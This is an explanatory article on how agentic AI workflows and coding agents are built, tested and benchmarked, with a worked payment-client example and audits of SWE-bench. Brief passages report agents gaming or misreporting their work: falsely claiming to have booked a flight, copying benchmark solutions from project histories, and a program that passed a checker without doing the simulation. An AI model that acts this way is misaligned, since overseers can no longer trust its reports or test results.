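# Agentic AI workflows: how iterative and multi-agent systems are built, chosen, measured and overseen

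## What an agentic workflow is

An agentic workflow is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a result over many steps, adjusting later steps to the results of earlier ones. The workflow is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to text. It also includes tools the model can use, checks on the model's work, and people who set the task and judge the outcome. Most of the examples below come from programming, because a computer can check whether code works by running it.

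### From one answer to a loop

The simplest way to use a language model is single-model use, in which a user sends one request to one model and takes its answer as the final product. For example, a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, and the model writes one. The user still has to check whether the function runs and fits the project, because the model was given neither the project nor the result of running the code.

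The first addition is tools, which are programs that the model can request, such as a web search, a file reader or a command line. The model writes the request in an agreed format, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a survey of AI agents in 2026, the harness also assembles the text that the model reads, enforces limits on which files the model may change, and determines when a person must approve a step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers published in December 2024, mentions one way of attaching tools, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting a model to tools that other companies have built.

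The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness resends the instructions, the earlier tool requests and their results each time. This history lets a later request build on earlier ones. All the text the model receives at a given step is its context, and every model has a maximum context size, called the context window. Because the history grows with each tool call, the harness has to condense older material on a long run, which can lose information, according to The Decoder.

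The harness calls the model in a loop. If the model replies with a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer. Developers commonly also set a maximum number of steps in case no answer comes. A language model used this way is an agent because it chooses its next action based on the context so far, acts through tools and receives the results.

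Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the loop into symbols. For a single agent at step t, their equations reduce to

αₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(αₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

Here h is the history, which initially (h₀) contains only the task. The decision rule π, in practice the language model, uses that history to choose an action α. The environment E returns an observation o, and ⊕ adds both the action and the observation to the history before the model chooses again. When the history outgrows the context window, the system truncates it. For simplicity, the middle equation omits the environment's current state, which also affects the observation. For example, the same test command can give different results before and after an edit.

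Suppose the task, h₀, is to repair a function, average(), that crashes on an empty list, and to leave all of the project's tests passing. The model's first action is to open the file, and the observation is the code, which divides by the length of the list. The second action edits the function to return an empty value for an empty list. The third runs the tests, and the observation is that the crash is gone but a different test now fails, because a report page not mentioned in h₀ tries to round the empty value. The model searches for every place that uses average(), finds two, adds a line to each to handle the empty case and runs the tests again. They all pass, so the model writes a summary instead of requesting a tool, and the loop ends. Single-model use would have produced only the first edit, which moved the crash to another file.

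A checker decides whether a result passes. In this example it was a test suite, but it can also be a compiler, a second model or a person. A round is one pass of generating or revising a result and checking it, and the repair took two. The acceptance test is the requirement, set before the run, that a result must meet to count as done. In this case, all tests had to pass. A false acceptance occurs when a wrong result passes the check, as the first edit would have if no test had covered the report page. The trace is the full record of the run, including its messages, actions, tool results and changes.

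Many tasks don't need an agentic workflow. Kim and colleagues offer a test for the ones that do. It takes the best expected score that any interactive procedure could reach on the task, subtracts the best that any single pass through a model could reach, and divides the difference by the first score. The task is agentic if the resulting fraction exceeds a threshold. For example, if interaction could solve 60% of a set of repairs and single answers could solve 15%, the fraction is 0.75. Nobody can observe the best possible procedure, and the threshold varies with the task, so the formula is more useful for thinking about tasks than for measuring them. The properties they look for in a benchmark are easier to apply: later actions depend on earlier observations, the agent has to search for important information it wasn't given, and it has to change its approach as it learns more. They add that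 which tasks count as agentic changes as models improve. Repairing real faults in software projects currently requires interaction, but a better model may one day do it in a single pass.

### Fixed paths and chosen paths

In the repair above, the model decided to search for other uses of average(). A programmer could instead have scripted the sequence in advance. One model call would propose an edit, a script would run the tests, and another call would revise the edit based on the failures, stopping after three tries. Anthropic uses the word "workflow" only for systems like this, whose path is set in code, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The scripted version is easier to predict and debug, but it will search the project for other uses of the function only if the programmer included that step. Anthropic therefore recommends workflows for well-defined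 tasks and agents for open-ended ones, where the number of steps can't be predicted, and warns that agents cost more and can compound their own errors.

The terminology is not settled. In *Building effective agents*, his note on the Anthropic guide, Willison complains that people who say "agent" mostly assume everyone else shares their definition. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Aragog*, use "agentic workflow" narrowly, only for fixed graphs in which each agent does a defined part of the work and passes its output to the next. They argue that fully autonomous systems often lack the structure and reliability that production requires. Across the workloads they measured, one request to such a workflow triggered 5.2 model calls on average, and those calls took up 79.4% of the time from request to result.

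Below, "agentic workflow" covers both fixed and chosen paths, since real systems mix them. The nodes in Dai and colleagues' graphs are agents with tools. The Decoder also describes the reverse, in which conventional automation is wrapped around an agent to limit its behaviour.

### The common patterns

*Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) distinguishes nine patterns. The last column gives the number of model calls each pattern makes in the paper's own system.

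| Pattern | What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | One call produces the answer, with or without tools. | 1 |
| Reasoning, then answering | One call writes out the reasoning and a second turns it into an answer. | 2 |
| Added verification | A further call criticizes the reasoning before the last one writes the answer. | 3 |
| Routing | A router passes the request to one of two specialized reasoners, which have different tools. | 3 |
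| Parallel parts | The system splits the question into independent parts, solves them at the same time and joins the results. | 4 |
| Voting | Several calls attempt the same question independently, and the majority answer wins. | 4 |
| Orchestrator and workers | An orchestrator plans, hands subtasks to workers and leaves the execution to them. | 4 |
| Evaluator and optimizer | One call generates, another evaluates, and the system refines the result until it settles or reaches a limit. | 4–7 |
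| Autonomous agent | A model reasons and calls tools repeatedly, with no separate evaluator. | 4 |

The four calls in the bottom row are specific to that system. An agent in Anthropic's sense may run for many turns, and repairing average() would already have taken more than four.

Some of the patterns look alike on a diagram. With parallel parts, as Anthropic describes them, the developer divides the work in advance, whereas an orchestrator divides it after reading the request. An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns parts of a task to other agents and combines what they return. It suits a change to a large program, where the files to alter depend on the task. Voting uses extra model calls on the same question, for instance by having several differently worded prompts search the same code for security holes. An evaluator is useful when the criteria are clear and the model can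 give the kind of comments that would help if they came from a person; Anthropic's example is literary translation. Routing can mean sending refund requests and technical questions to different prompts. It can also mean sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a capable model, and from here on "routing" refers to this choice among models.

Developers can combine patterns, tools and budgets in many ways. Taparia and colleagues count nine patterns, sixteen possible sets of tools for each of two agents, and three budget levels for each of three agents, which makes 62,208 configurations. They discard those that make no sense, such as ones that assign tools to a second agent in a single-agent system, and 41,904 remain. Anthropic advises starting with a single well-prepared model call and adding steps only when they demonstrably improve the outcome. This advice is based on its experience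 with dozens of customer teams and its own agents, not on a controlled comparison.

### Where the loop came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop an early and influential form. Researchers already knew that a model answers better if it first writes out its reasoning, which they call chain-of-thought prompting, and others had used models to pick actions. ReAct interleaved the two. The model wrote a thought, then an action, then read an observation, and repeated the cycle. In the notation above, a thought is an action that returns no observation and changes only the history. The researchers left the model, Google's PaLM-540B, unchanged and prompted it with a few worked examples written by people.

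With a crude Wikipedia tool, ReAct beat chain-of-thought at verifying factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that draw on several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues read 200 of the question-answering runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But errors of reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain-of-thought. These often included a new kind of error, in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In a text game of household tasks, ReAct used only one or two examples and beat systems trained on thousands by 34 percentage points.

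Researchers dispute how much of this came from the interleaving. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the examples in the same household game and attributes the performance to how closely they resembled the task. Changes as small as a synonym could disrupt that performance. If that is right, the early agents' performance depended more on human-written examples than their designers thought.

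Two methods from 2023 added revision to the loop. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had one model generate an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, with a separate prompt for each task. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues turned the result of each attempt (a pass, a fail or a score) into a written note and put it in the model's context for the next attempt. Over twelve such steps, this raised success in the household game by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. AutoGPT, an open-source program from spring 2023, brought the idea to a wide public by letting anyone type in a goal and leave GPT-4 to set its own subtasks. Like ReAct in its main form, all three prompted an already trained model rather than training it to act.

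Yet Yao and colleagues had already found that training could make ReAct work better in smaller models. With prompting alone, these models did worse with ReAct than with any of the three simpler methods tested. After training on just 3,000 successful ReAct runs, they did best with ReAct, and a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) outperformed every prompting method on a model with 62 billion. Developers have since built the behaviour into the models they sell. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro write plans, follow and adapt them, and use tools without anyone laying out the steps. It also describes how an earlier OpenAI model, o3, analysed an image by searching the web, writing code to enlarge a detail and searching again before it answered. Hand-written examples have become largely unnecessary, which presumably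 makes the 2024 criticism much weaker for current models. Users mostly notice that a model can manage longer and messier tasks. Researchers express that length as a time horizon, the working time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

According to Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, early coding assistants suggested lines or completed functions, while the agents of late 2026 take an instruction, change several files, run the tests and submit the result for review. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, reports that agents started over 40% of its pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Tom's Hardware, *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*).

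## Setting the task and the test of success

Before a run starts, someone has to decide whether the task needs a loop, write down what the agent must produce, choose the test the result must pass, and set limits on time and money. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, argue from their own projects that such decisions now delay work more than programming does, since AI tools do so much of the programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, gives some support for this. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and the agent made most decisions about how to do it. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew the subject of the work well, yet people in other occupations succeeded at coding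 tasks nearly as often as software engineers.

### Whether the task needs a loop

Anthropic advises trying a single model call first. It says that for many applications, one call is usually enough if the developer supplies the relevant documents and a few worked examples. Anthropic earns more when customers make more calls, so this advice is not self-serving. If a single call does well on a sample of real cases, a loop adds unnecessary cost and delay.

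If an agent does a task badly, a loop will help only if the agent gets feedback showing that its work is wrong. Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the manual for Claude Code, warns that the agent stops when the work looks finished. Without a check that the agent can run, the user has to notice every mistake. The check can be anything whose result the agent can read, such as a script that compares a screenshot with a design.

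The work should also depend on what the agent finds along the way, as the repair of average() did when a failing test led to the report page. If the steps are known in advance, ordinary software can usually carry them out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that rule-based software handles badly: decisions with many exceptions, such as approving refunds; rules that have become too complicated to maintain; and documents with no fixed format, such as insurance claims.

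The same reasoning applies to single steps. In *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) describe a workflow that turned news into podcasts, in which an agent published the results to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol. The agent chose tools inconsistently and guessed at their inputs. Rewriting its instructions several times didn't fix this, but giving it one purpose-built function did. For steps that don't require understanding language, they recommend that the surrounding program call the function without a model, because a plain function is cheaper and easier to test. This is one team's experience with one workflow, though few programmers would dispute the principle.

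Finally, *How to Build Effective AI Agents Without Overengineering Them* (Zhang, 2025), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, advises checking, before letting an agent act alone, how severe an error would be and how easily anyone would discover it. A team can discard a bad edit to a copy of its code, but it can't take back an email the agent has sent. Undo features may also cover less than users expect. Claude Code saves copies of files so that users can go back, but it restores only changes made with its own editing tools, not those made by shell commands or outside programs. OpenAI suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The harness can then pause before a high-risk action.

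### The specification of a payment client

Suppose a shop's software charges customers through a payment client, the code that sends requests over the network to a payment provider. Requests sometimes fail, and the shop wants the client to retry a failed request at most three times and never charge a customer twice. The task suits a loop because tests can check the result and the agent has to find out how the existing code reports errors. The shop can also discard any mistake if the agent works on a copy of the code and uses the provider's test mode, in which no money moves.

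The two requirements conflict. If the provider refuses the connection, it has taken no money and a retry is safe. But if the client gets no reply, the provider may have taken the money and the reply may have been lost, so a retry could charge the customer again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a payment and repeats on every retry. If the provider has already handled a payment with that key, it returns the earlier result without charging again.

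The shop's one-sentence request is also ambiguous, because "at most three times" could mean three requests in all or three after the first. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, sets a useful standard here: two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a result passes. Anthropic adds that a good specification names the files and interfaces involved, says what is out of scope and ends with a check of the whole feature. For the payment client it might read:

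- Change the function charge() in the payment client, but keep its name, inputs and return values.
- Send the request again if the connection fails, the provider reports a server error or no answer comes within ten seconds. Send at most three retries after the first request, so four requests in all.
- Do not retry if the provider declines the card.
- Never charge a customer twice for one order. The provider accepts an idempotency key with each request.
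- Leave the checkout page and the stored orders alone.
- The work is done when the five new tests and all existing tests pass, and a trial purchase in the provider's test mode produces exactly one charge.

The five tests replace the provider with a small stand-in program that behaves as each test specifies and records the charges it has made.

| What the stand-in provider does | What the test requires |
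|---|---|
| Accepts the first request | One request, one charge |
| Reports a server error twice, then accepts | Three requests, one charge |
| Reports a server error every time | Four requests, no charge, an error returned to the shop |
| Declines the card | One request, no charge |
| Takes no money and never answers | Four requests, no charge, an error returned to the shop |

The tests include the declined card because a client tested only on failures that deserve a retry might retry everything. Anthropic had this problem with web search, where testing only questions that need a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The tests also count requests and charges without prescribing how the code should work. Anthropic recommends judging what an agent produced over checking its exact steps, since agents often find valid methods that the test's designer didn't foresee.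 The agent's own report isn't enough to establish success, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

But the tests don't check the specification's requirement to "never charge a customer twice", because none of them covers a reply that is lost after the provider takes the money. Suppose the agent writes a client that creates a new idempotency key for every request. This client passes all five tests, because the stand-in never accepts more than one request, and it passes the trial purchase, because the first request succeeds. Once the shop goes live and a reply gets lost, the client retries with a new key and the provider charges the customer again. A sixth test would catch this error by having the stand-in take the money, drop its reply and answer the retry, and then requiring exactly one charge.

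Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a result known to be right, and confirming that it passes the tests. A pass proves the task is possible and the tests accept at least one correct answer. A correct client passes all five tests here, so this check would not have exposed the missing one. Running the tests on a deliberately wrong client, such as the one with new keys, would have exposed it.

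The budget should be as precise as the tests. For the payment client, the shop might allow five rounds, one hour and $10 of model use. The shop should also say what happens when the budget runs out, because a run can end with its check still failing. Claude Code, for instance, lets a user install a script that stops the agent from finishing until a check passes, but lets the agent finish anyway after the script has blocked it eight times in a row. A sensible instruction for when the budget runs out is to leave the shop's main code unchanged and list the tests that still fail.

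### How much a passed test proves

SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) published in 2023, has some of the most closely scrutinized acceptance tests. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair; others passed before and should still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

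OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One such problem, in the mathematics library SymPy, came from a change that fixed three faults. Its tests cover all three, but its description covers only one.

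The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and these would be more likely to have broken tests. But even if the other 362 problems are perfect, at least about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated to be incorrect, ambiguous or impossible.

Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included the detail that a required but unmentioned parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. A pass on such a problem may show only that the answer was in the model's training data.

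OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, examines the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731). A parallel review by engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher. Even on the lower count, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks.

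Both audits mostly found tests that were too strict. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether tests are too lenient. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and said whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. The main comparison counts a patch as a success only if it passed the tests and a maintainer would merge it.

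Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them who wrote which patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate therefore scores 50%. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style and project conventions, but in others the patch broke other code or failed to fix the original fault. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions, though METR warns that these estimates are less stable than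 its usual ones.

The study does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human contributors normally get, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. METR did ask them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study is a year old, so the gap may have changed.

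METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of these problems. This contradicts OpenAI's audit less than it seems to, because the sample was small and not random, and METR counted valid patches that the tests had actually rejected, while OpenAI counted tests that could reject a valid patch.

### Signs of a badly set task

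The usual sign that tests are rejecting correct work is that every attempt at a task fails. Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the task is more likely broken than too hard. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher corrected such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness. The payment client task would have the same problem if a sixth test imported a function, make_key(), that the specification didn't mention. The remedy is to read the failed runs and either add the hidden requirement to the specification or remove it from the test.

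Tests that accept wrong work are harder to notice, because a pass gives nobody a reason to look further. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers identified tests that checked too little as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the reviewing agents. An agent can also exploit such tests, and every retry gives a wrong result another chance to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. To find gaps like the one in the payment tests, someone has to read passing results and deliberately try wrong solutions.

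Some requirements, including many of the style rules behind METR's rejections, appear in neither the specification nor the tests. Bandara and colleagues observe that organizations seldom write down the informal rules and exceptions that experienced staff apply. The payment specification, for example, doesn't state how long to wait between retries. If the provider is overloaded and thousands of clients retry at once, they can keep it from recovering. A payments engineer would probably have thought of that, but a shopkeeper probably wouldn't. For larger features, Anthropic suggests having the agent interview the user about edge cases and trade-offs, write the answers into a specification and begin the work in a new session. Such an interview could easily cover waiting times, but a rule that only the shop's accountant knows will come up only if the accountant takes part.

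## Generating, checking and revising code in a loop

With the specification, tests and budget ready, the shop can start the agent on the payment client. Suppose the shop has also added the missing sixth test, which covers a lost reply.

### One run of the payment client

The first request to the model contains the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the shop's specification. The table shows one plausible run from there. The step in each row adds to the context.

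| Step | What the agent does | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searches the project for charge(), then opens the payment client and its tests | The search results and the files, which show that the client reports every failure as the same error with a different code |
| Plan | Lists the codes that deserve a retry and decides to attach an idempotency key | The plan |
| Edit | Puts the request in a retry loop that creates a new key each time | The edit and the tool's confirmation |
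| Test, round 1 | Runs all the tests | Five new tests pass. The lost-reply test expected one charge and found two. |
| Read the failure | Opens the stand-in provider's record of requests | Two requests for one payment, with different keys |
| Revise | Creates one key when the client starts and reuses it | The second edit |
| Test, round 2 | Runs all the tests | All six new tests pass. An older test that pays for two orders finds only one charge. |
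| Revise | Creates a key at the start of each call to charge(), before the first request | The third edit |
| Test, round 3 | Runs all the tests and the trial purchase | Everything passes, with one charge for the trial purchase |
| Stop | Writes a summary instead of requesting a tool | Nothing further |

The second version failed because all payments now shared one key, so the provider treated the second order as a repeat of the first. The six new tests missed this because each started a fresh client and made a single payment.

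By the third round, the agent still needs the specification, the current code and the reasons for the two failures, but it has little use for the search results or the first test log. If it loses the reason for the second failure, it might go back to the shared key.

Harnesses differ widely in what they discard. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, discards nothing and crashes when the context window is full. SWE-agent keeps the first and the most recent tool results and omits those in between. OpenCode first cuts old tool results, keeping the latest 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and has a model summarize the history only if that isn't enough. Gemini CLI summarizes the history, then uses another model call to check for lost information. Prometheus clears some of its messages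 before each new attempt.

A system can remove material from the context and still keep it in the trace. OpenHands, for example, stores every event permanently and changes only which events it sends to the model. If the payment agent goes wrong in round three, a programmer can still look up what happened in round one.

### Tests, people and other models as critics

In this run, all the feedback came from running code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists the evidence a single attempt can produce: a patch, the build result, the names of failed tests, the crash location, the tool calls and measurements of resource use. Few other kinds of work produce so much evidence so easily. A compiler, which translates code and rejects anything that breaks the rules of the language, would have accepted all three versions of the client. The tests rejected two of them but showed only that the number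 of charges was wrong, so the agent had to find the cause itself.

Tests that the agent writes are weaker evidence, because they can reflect its misunderstanding of the task. Rombaut cites an experiment in which instructions to write more or fewer tests changed the share of solved problems by at most 2.6 percentage points.

A person can explain why code failed as well as judge whether it works. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson and colleagues took 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests and collected two comments on each from a group of 16 programmers. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 1.58 times as often with the programmers' comments as with its own, and the difference was larger on harder problems. GPT-4's comments were inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers'. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the size of this gap is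 out of date. The experiment does show that an accurate test result isn't enough to fix a program if the model misreads the cause of the failure.

A person may also notice faults that no test covers. The client that passed in round three still creates a new key for every call to charge(), so if a customer double-clicks and the checkout page calls the function twice, the customer is charged twice for one order. The specification forbids this, but each of the six tests calls the function only once. A payments engineer who read the patch might well ask about it.

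A second model can also read the patch, at far lower cost, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges, so the majority of nine verdicts was barely more useful than a single verdict. On GPQA, a set of science questions, wrong answers convinced fewer judges, and using nine verdicts instead of one raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of attempts. Whether extra verdicts help therefore depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes, which a developer can find out only by testing them on cases with known answers.

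### Whether models can correct themselves

The simplest way to get criticism of a model's work is to ask the same model for it. Self-Refine relied on this, but later in 2023 Huang and colleagues questioned its value in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Huang's group found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Critics also pointed out that some of the reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. With that access, a loop can revise only the wrong answers and so never spoil a right one, but in real use nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

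Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and often correct themselves along the way. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output but could catch the same errors when they came from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the error was often enough to trigger a correction. Several reasoning models produce such words unprompted, whereas the example conversations used to train other models seldom contain them. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors partway through a model's reasoning and found that even models without special training could recover within the same response. Models seem to have been able to correct themselves before reasoning training, which made them do so more routinely.

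A separate review should add less when a model already corrects itself while it reasons, and Stav and colleagues found roughly this in five models. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, and a review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 76% to 94%. The strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 97% to 100%.

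Answers are much harder to check on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. A review changed 10.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points. Stav and colleagues didn't test code, and they compared the reviewed answer only with the first answer, so part of the gain may have come from a second try. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

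Other evidence is less encouraging. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) studied self-correction in small models, including reasoning models, and found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. Its unconfirmed hypothesis is that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper.

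Even accurate criticism helps only if the model can act on it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a condition for this. Let π be the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, R the share of those that a retry puts right, and D the share of wrongly flagged answers that a retry spoils. Retrying the flagged answers raises accuracy only if

πR > (1 − π)D

In that paper's experiment, about 88% of the flags were correct, but retrying fixed only 12% of the flagged errors, and no retry policy improved accuracy significantly. Perfect flagging would have added at most 58 correct answers. Doubling the repair rate would have added about as many, and the repair rate had far more room to improve.

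A model's self-review of code is useful for requirements that no test covers, such as the double click, but it can't replace running the tests. Without a test, a loop also has no good way to choose among its versions. In the setup described by *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), a revising agent with a test returns a version that passed, while one without a test returns its last version.

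### What retries can achieve

The double-charging client is a false acceptance, and every retry is another opportunity for one. Suppose that each attempt at a task is right with probability p, independently of the others. The checker accepts every right result and a share f of the wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first accepted result. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise rejected. Only a rejection leads to another attempt, so an accepted result is right with probability

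p / (p + (1 − p)f)

regardless of how many attempts came before it. For N attempts, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending with a right result becomes

[p / (p + (1 − p)f)] × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − f))ᴺ]

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. More attempts bring it closer to 1 but leave the first factor unchanged, so the product of the two cannot rise above the first factor.

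| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | Share of wrong results accepted (f) | Right after 1 attempt | Right within 5 | Wrong result accepted within 5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 40% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% | 83% | 12% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 31% | 53% |

With p = 0.4 and a perfect checker, all five attempts fail in only 8% of runs (0.6⁵), so 92% of runs succeed. If the checker accepts one wrong result in ten, the success rate falls to 83%, and no number of retries can raise it above 87%. On the harder task in the last row, five attempts are almost as likely to end in a false acceptance as in a right result. Better tests help more on this task than further attempts. Halving the false-acceptance rate f to 0.05 raises the maximum success rate from 53% to 69%.

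Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, to accept or reject programs, then ran a much larger set of tests to establish which accepted programs were right. For many weaker models, so many of the accepted programs were wrong that even unlimited retries couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

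They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each incorrect program accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

The simple formula doesn't predict that result, because it treats the fifth attempt as just as likely to succeed as the first. If that were true, retrying would be worthwhile either indefinitely or not at all. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the ones that reach later attempts tend to be harder. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.7 and half have p = 0.05, with f = 0.1 for both. A result accepted on the first attempt is right 86% of the time. After three rejections, the task has a 97% chance of being a hard one, and a result accepted on the fourth attempt is right only 43% of the time.

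Retries also help less than an average success rate suggests when problems vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in one mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a right answer for 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

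The value of f depends on the model as well as the tests. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce more false acceptances, but their main comparison uses a different measure, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both findings can hold, since a strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a ceiling of 97%, while a weak one with p = 0.2 and f = 0.05 has a ceiling of 83%. The strong model's rare mistakes look more plausible, so a team that changes models should measure f again.

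Checkers can also reject correct results. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own checkers. Of these, 24 made the checkers reject correct work, and two made them accept incorrect work. In one of those two cases, a checker gave full marks for a fluid simulation to a 134-line program that evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of simulating anything.

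Stroebl and colleagues consider wrong rejections less serious because the agent can try again. In 19 cases where *CP-Agent* (2026), a system for programming contests, rejected correct code, the error never turned a success into a failure. The 14 runs that succeeded needed 5.6 extra steps on average.

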